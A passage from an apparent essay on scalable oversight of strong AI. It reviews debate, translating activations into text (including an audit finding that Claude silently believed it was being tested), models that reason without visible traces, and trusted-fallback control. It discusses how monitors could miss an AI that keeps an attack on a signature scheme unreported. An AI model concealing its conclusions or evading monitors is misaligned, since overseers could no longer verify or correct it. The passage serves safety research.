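These are large improvements, but a debater can settle many questions about a story by quoting the right sentence. An overseer of a strong deducer may already have all the premises and be unable to see what follows from them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, comes closer to this situation because it includes tasks, such as mathematics, in which the judge is a weaker model but has the same information as the debaters. On these tasks, debate still worked better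 than a single adviser who argued for a randomly assigned answer, but the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone. There is therefore good evidence that debate can make up for missing information, but much less that it can make up for weaker reasoning.

### Reading the model's internal activity

An overseer can look inside a model instead of waiting for it to present an argument. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which mean nothing to a human reader. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to translate them into ordinary language. One copy of a model learns to describe the activations in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction,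 so the description has to contain information about what the activations represent.

Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and these agents did better than agents using other methods.

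The training does not directly reward a description for being true, though, so a description could contain a false detail that does not affect the reconstruction. The researchers therefore confirmed their findings about Claude with other methods. An overseer who has to decide quickly whether to stop a system may not have time to do that.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic wants such tools soon. People can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes down, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing any. OpenAI has likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full explanation of how neural networks work, but it now prioritises research that could improve safety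 immediately or within about 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating internal activity into text, but Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neither team now treats a complete explanation of a model as its main route to safety.

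Even a perfect translation would not remove the gap between a system's reasoning and its overseer's. Suppose a monitor had reported, while Claude was working on HAWK, that the model had found an automorphism of the lattice. A cryptographer would have been alarmed, but an overseer who knew nothing about lattices would have had to ask why it mattered and then check the explanation. She could at least have learned from inspection that there was something to ask about.

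### Conclusions that nobody presents

If a system finds a way to break a signature scheme and doesn't report it, overseers have no proof to check and critics have no claim to challenge.

She could ask the system whether it has found an attack. If it says that no attack exists, she can demand a proof, although nobody knows how to prove this for most schemes in use. If it says only that it hasn't found one, no mathematical proof will help, because the claim is about what the system has done. Records of its messages and calculations provide some evidence. But a model that can solve problems without writing down its reasoning may reach a conclusion without leaving a trace in those records. Reliable inspection of the model itself would help most in such cases.

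She could also ask a second system to look for an attack, and reward it for finding anything the first left out. She can check any attack it finds, but she learns less if it finds none, since one of the two copies of Claude that considered the key idea for HAWK dismissed it. She also has to think of asking about signature schemes. What a system knows has endless consequences, so no list of questions will cover all the dangerous ones.

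Other conclusions are hard to check because people have no agreed test for them. Mathematicians may disagree about whether a new definition is worth studying, and it can take them decades to find out. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context, so even a perfect test for fakes would not show whether a photograph is misinformation. Debate can reduce a question like this to a smaller one, but a person still has to answer that one. If people tend to make the same mistake about it, training will reward the debater whose argument fits the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the problems their protocol leaves open.

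### Limiting what the system can do

An overseer may not need to know what a system has concluded. In Demski's example, Bob can't predict Alice's route to the cheese, but he could still keep her from it by locking the larder. On this view, the overseer should keep the system's actions within safe limits instead of trying to match its reasoning.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, defends it by arguing that a world model can be useful without being exact. For example, a model that implies only that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be right even if nobody can predict the temperature itself. While the machine runs, a monitor compares what happens with what the model allows, and switches to a more cautious way of operating if they disagree.

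Engineers already have a design that works like this. A capable but unpredictable controller runs a machine while a simple, trusted one stands by. The overseer only has to verify, repeatedly, that for the next couple of steps the machine will stay in a condition from which the trusted controller could recover. She doesn't have to understand the capable controller's plan or prove that it will always be safe.

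In the comments on Dickson's post, Steve Omohundro, another co-author, recommends a similar arrangement for designs and computer code. An untrusted AI system would supply each design with a proof that it meets the overseer's requirements, and a trusted program would check the proof with little computation. Fallenstein and Soares's system follows the same principle by using a safe fallback unless it has a proof that another option is at least as good.

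This reply is strong for machines whose surroundings people understand well, but weaker when a system can affect things that nobody has modelled. Another commenter on Dickson's post gives an example from software. Programmers can prove that a program will never run two motors in opposite directions at once. But to prove that it will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in a database on the internet, they would need a specification that covered every system the program might contact, including bugs that nobody has discovered.

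Short time horizons also help only if the overseer can undo what has happened. A trusted controller can slow a car down, but it can't make people forget an attack on a signature scheme once they have read about it. Safe limits on a system that produces text would have to exclude any text with dangerous consequences, and the overseer may be unable to work out what those consequences are. She could forbid all work on cryptography, which would be easier to enforce, but that would have prevented Claude from warning HAWK's designers about the weakness in their scheme.
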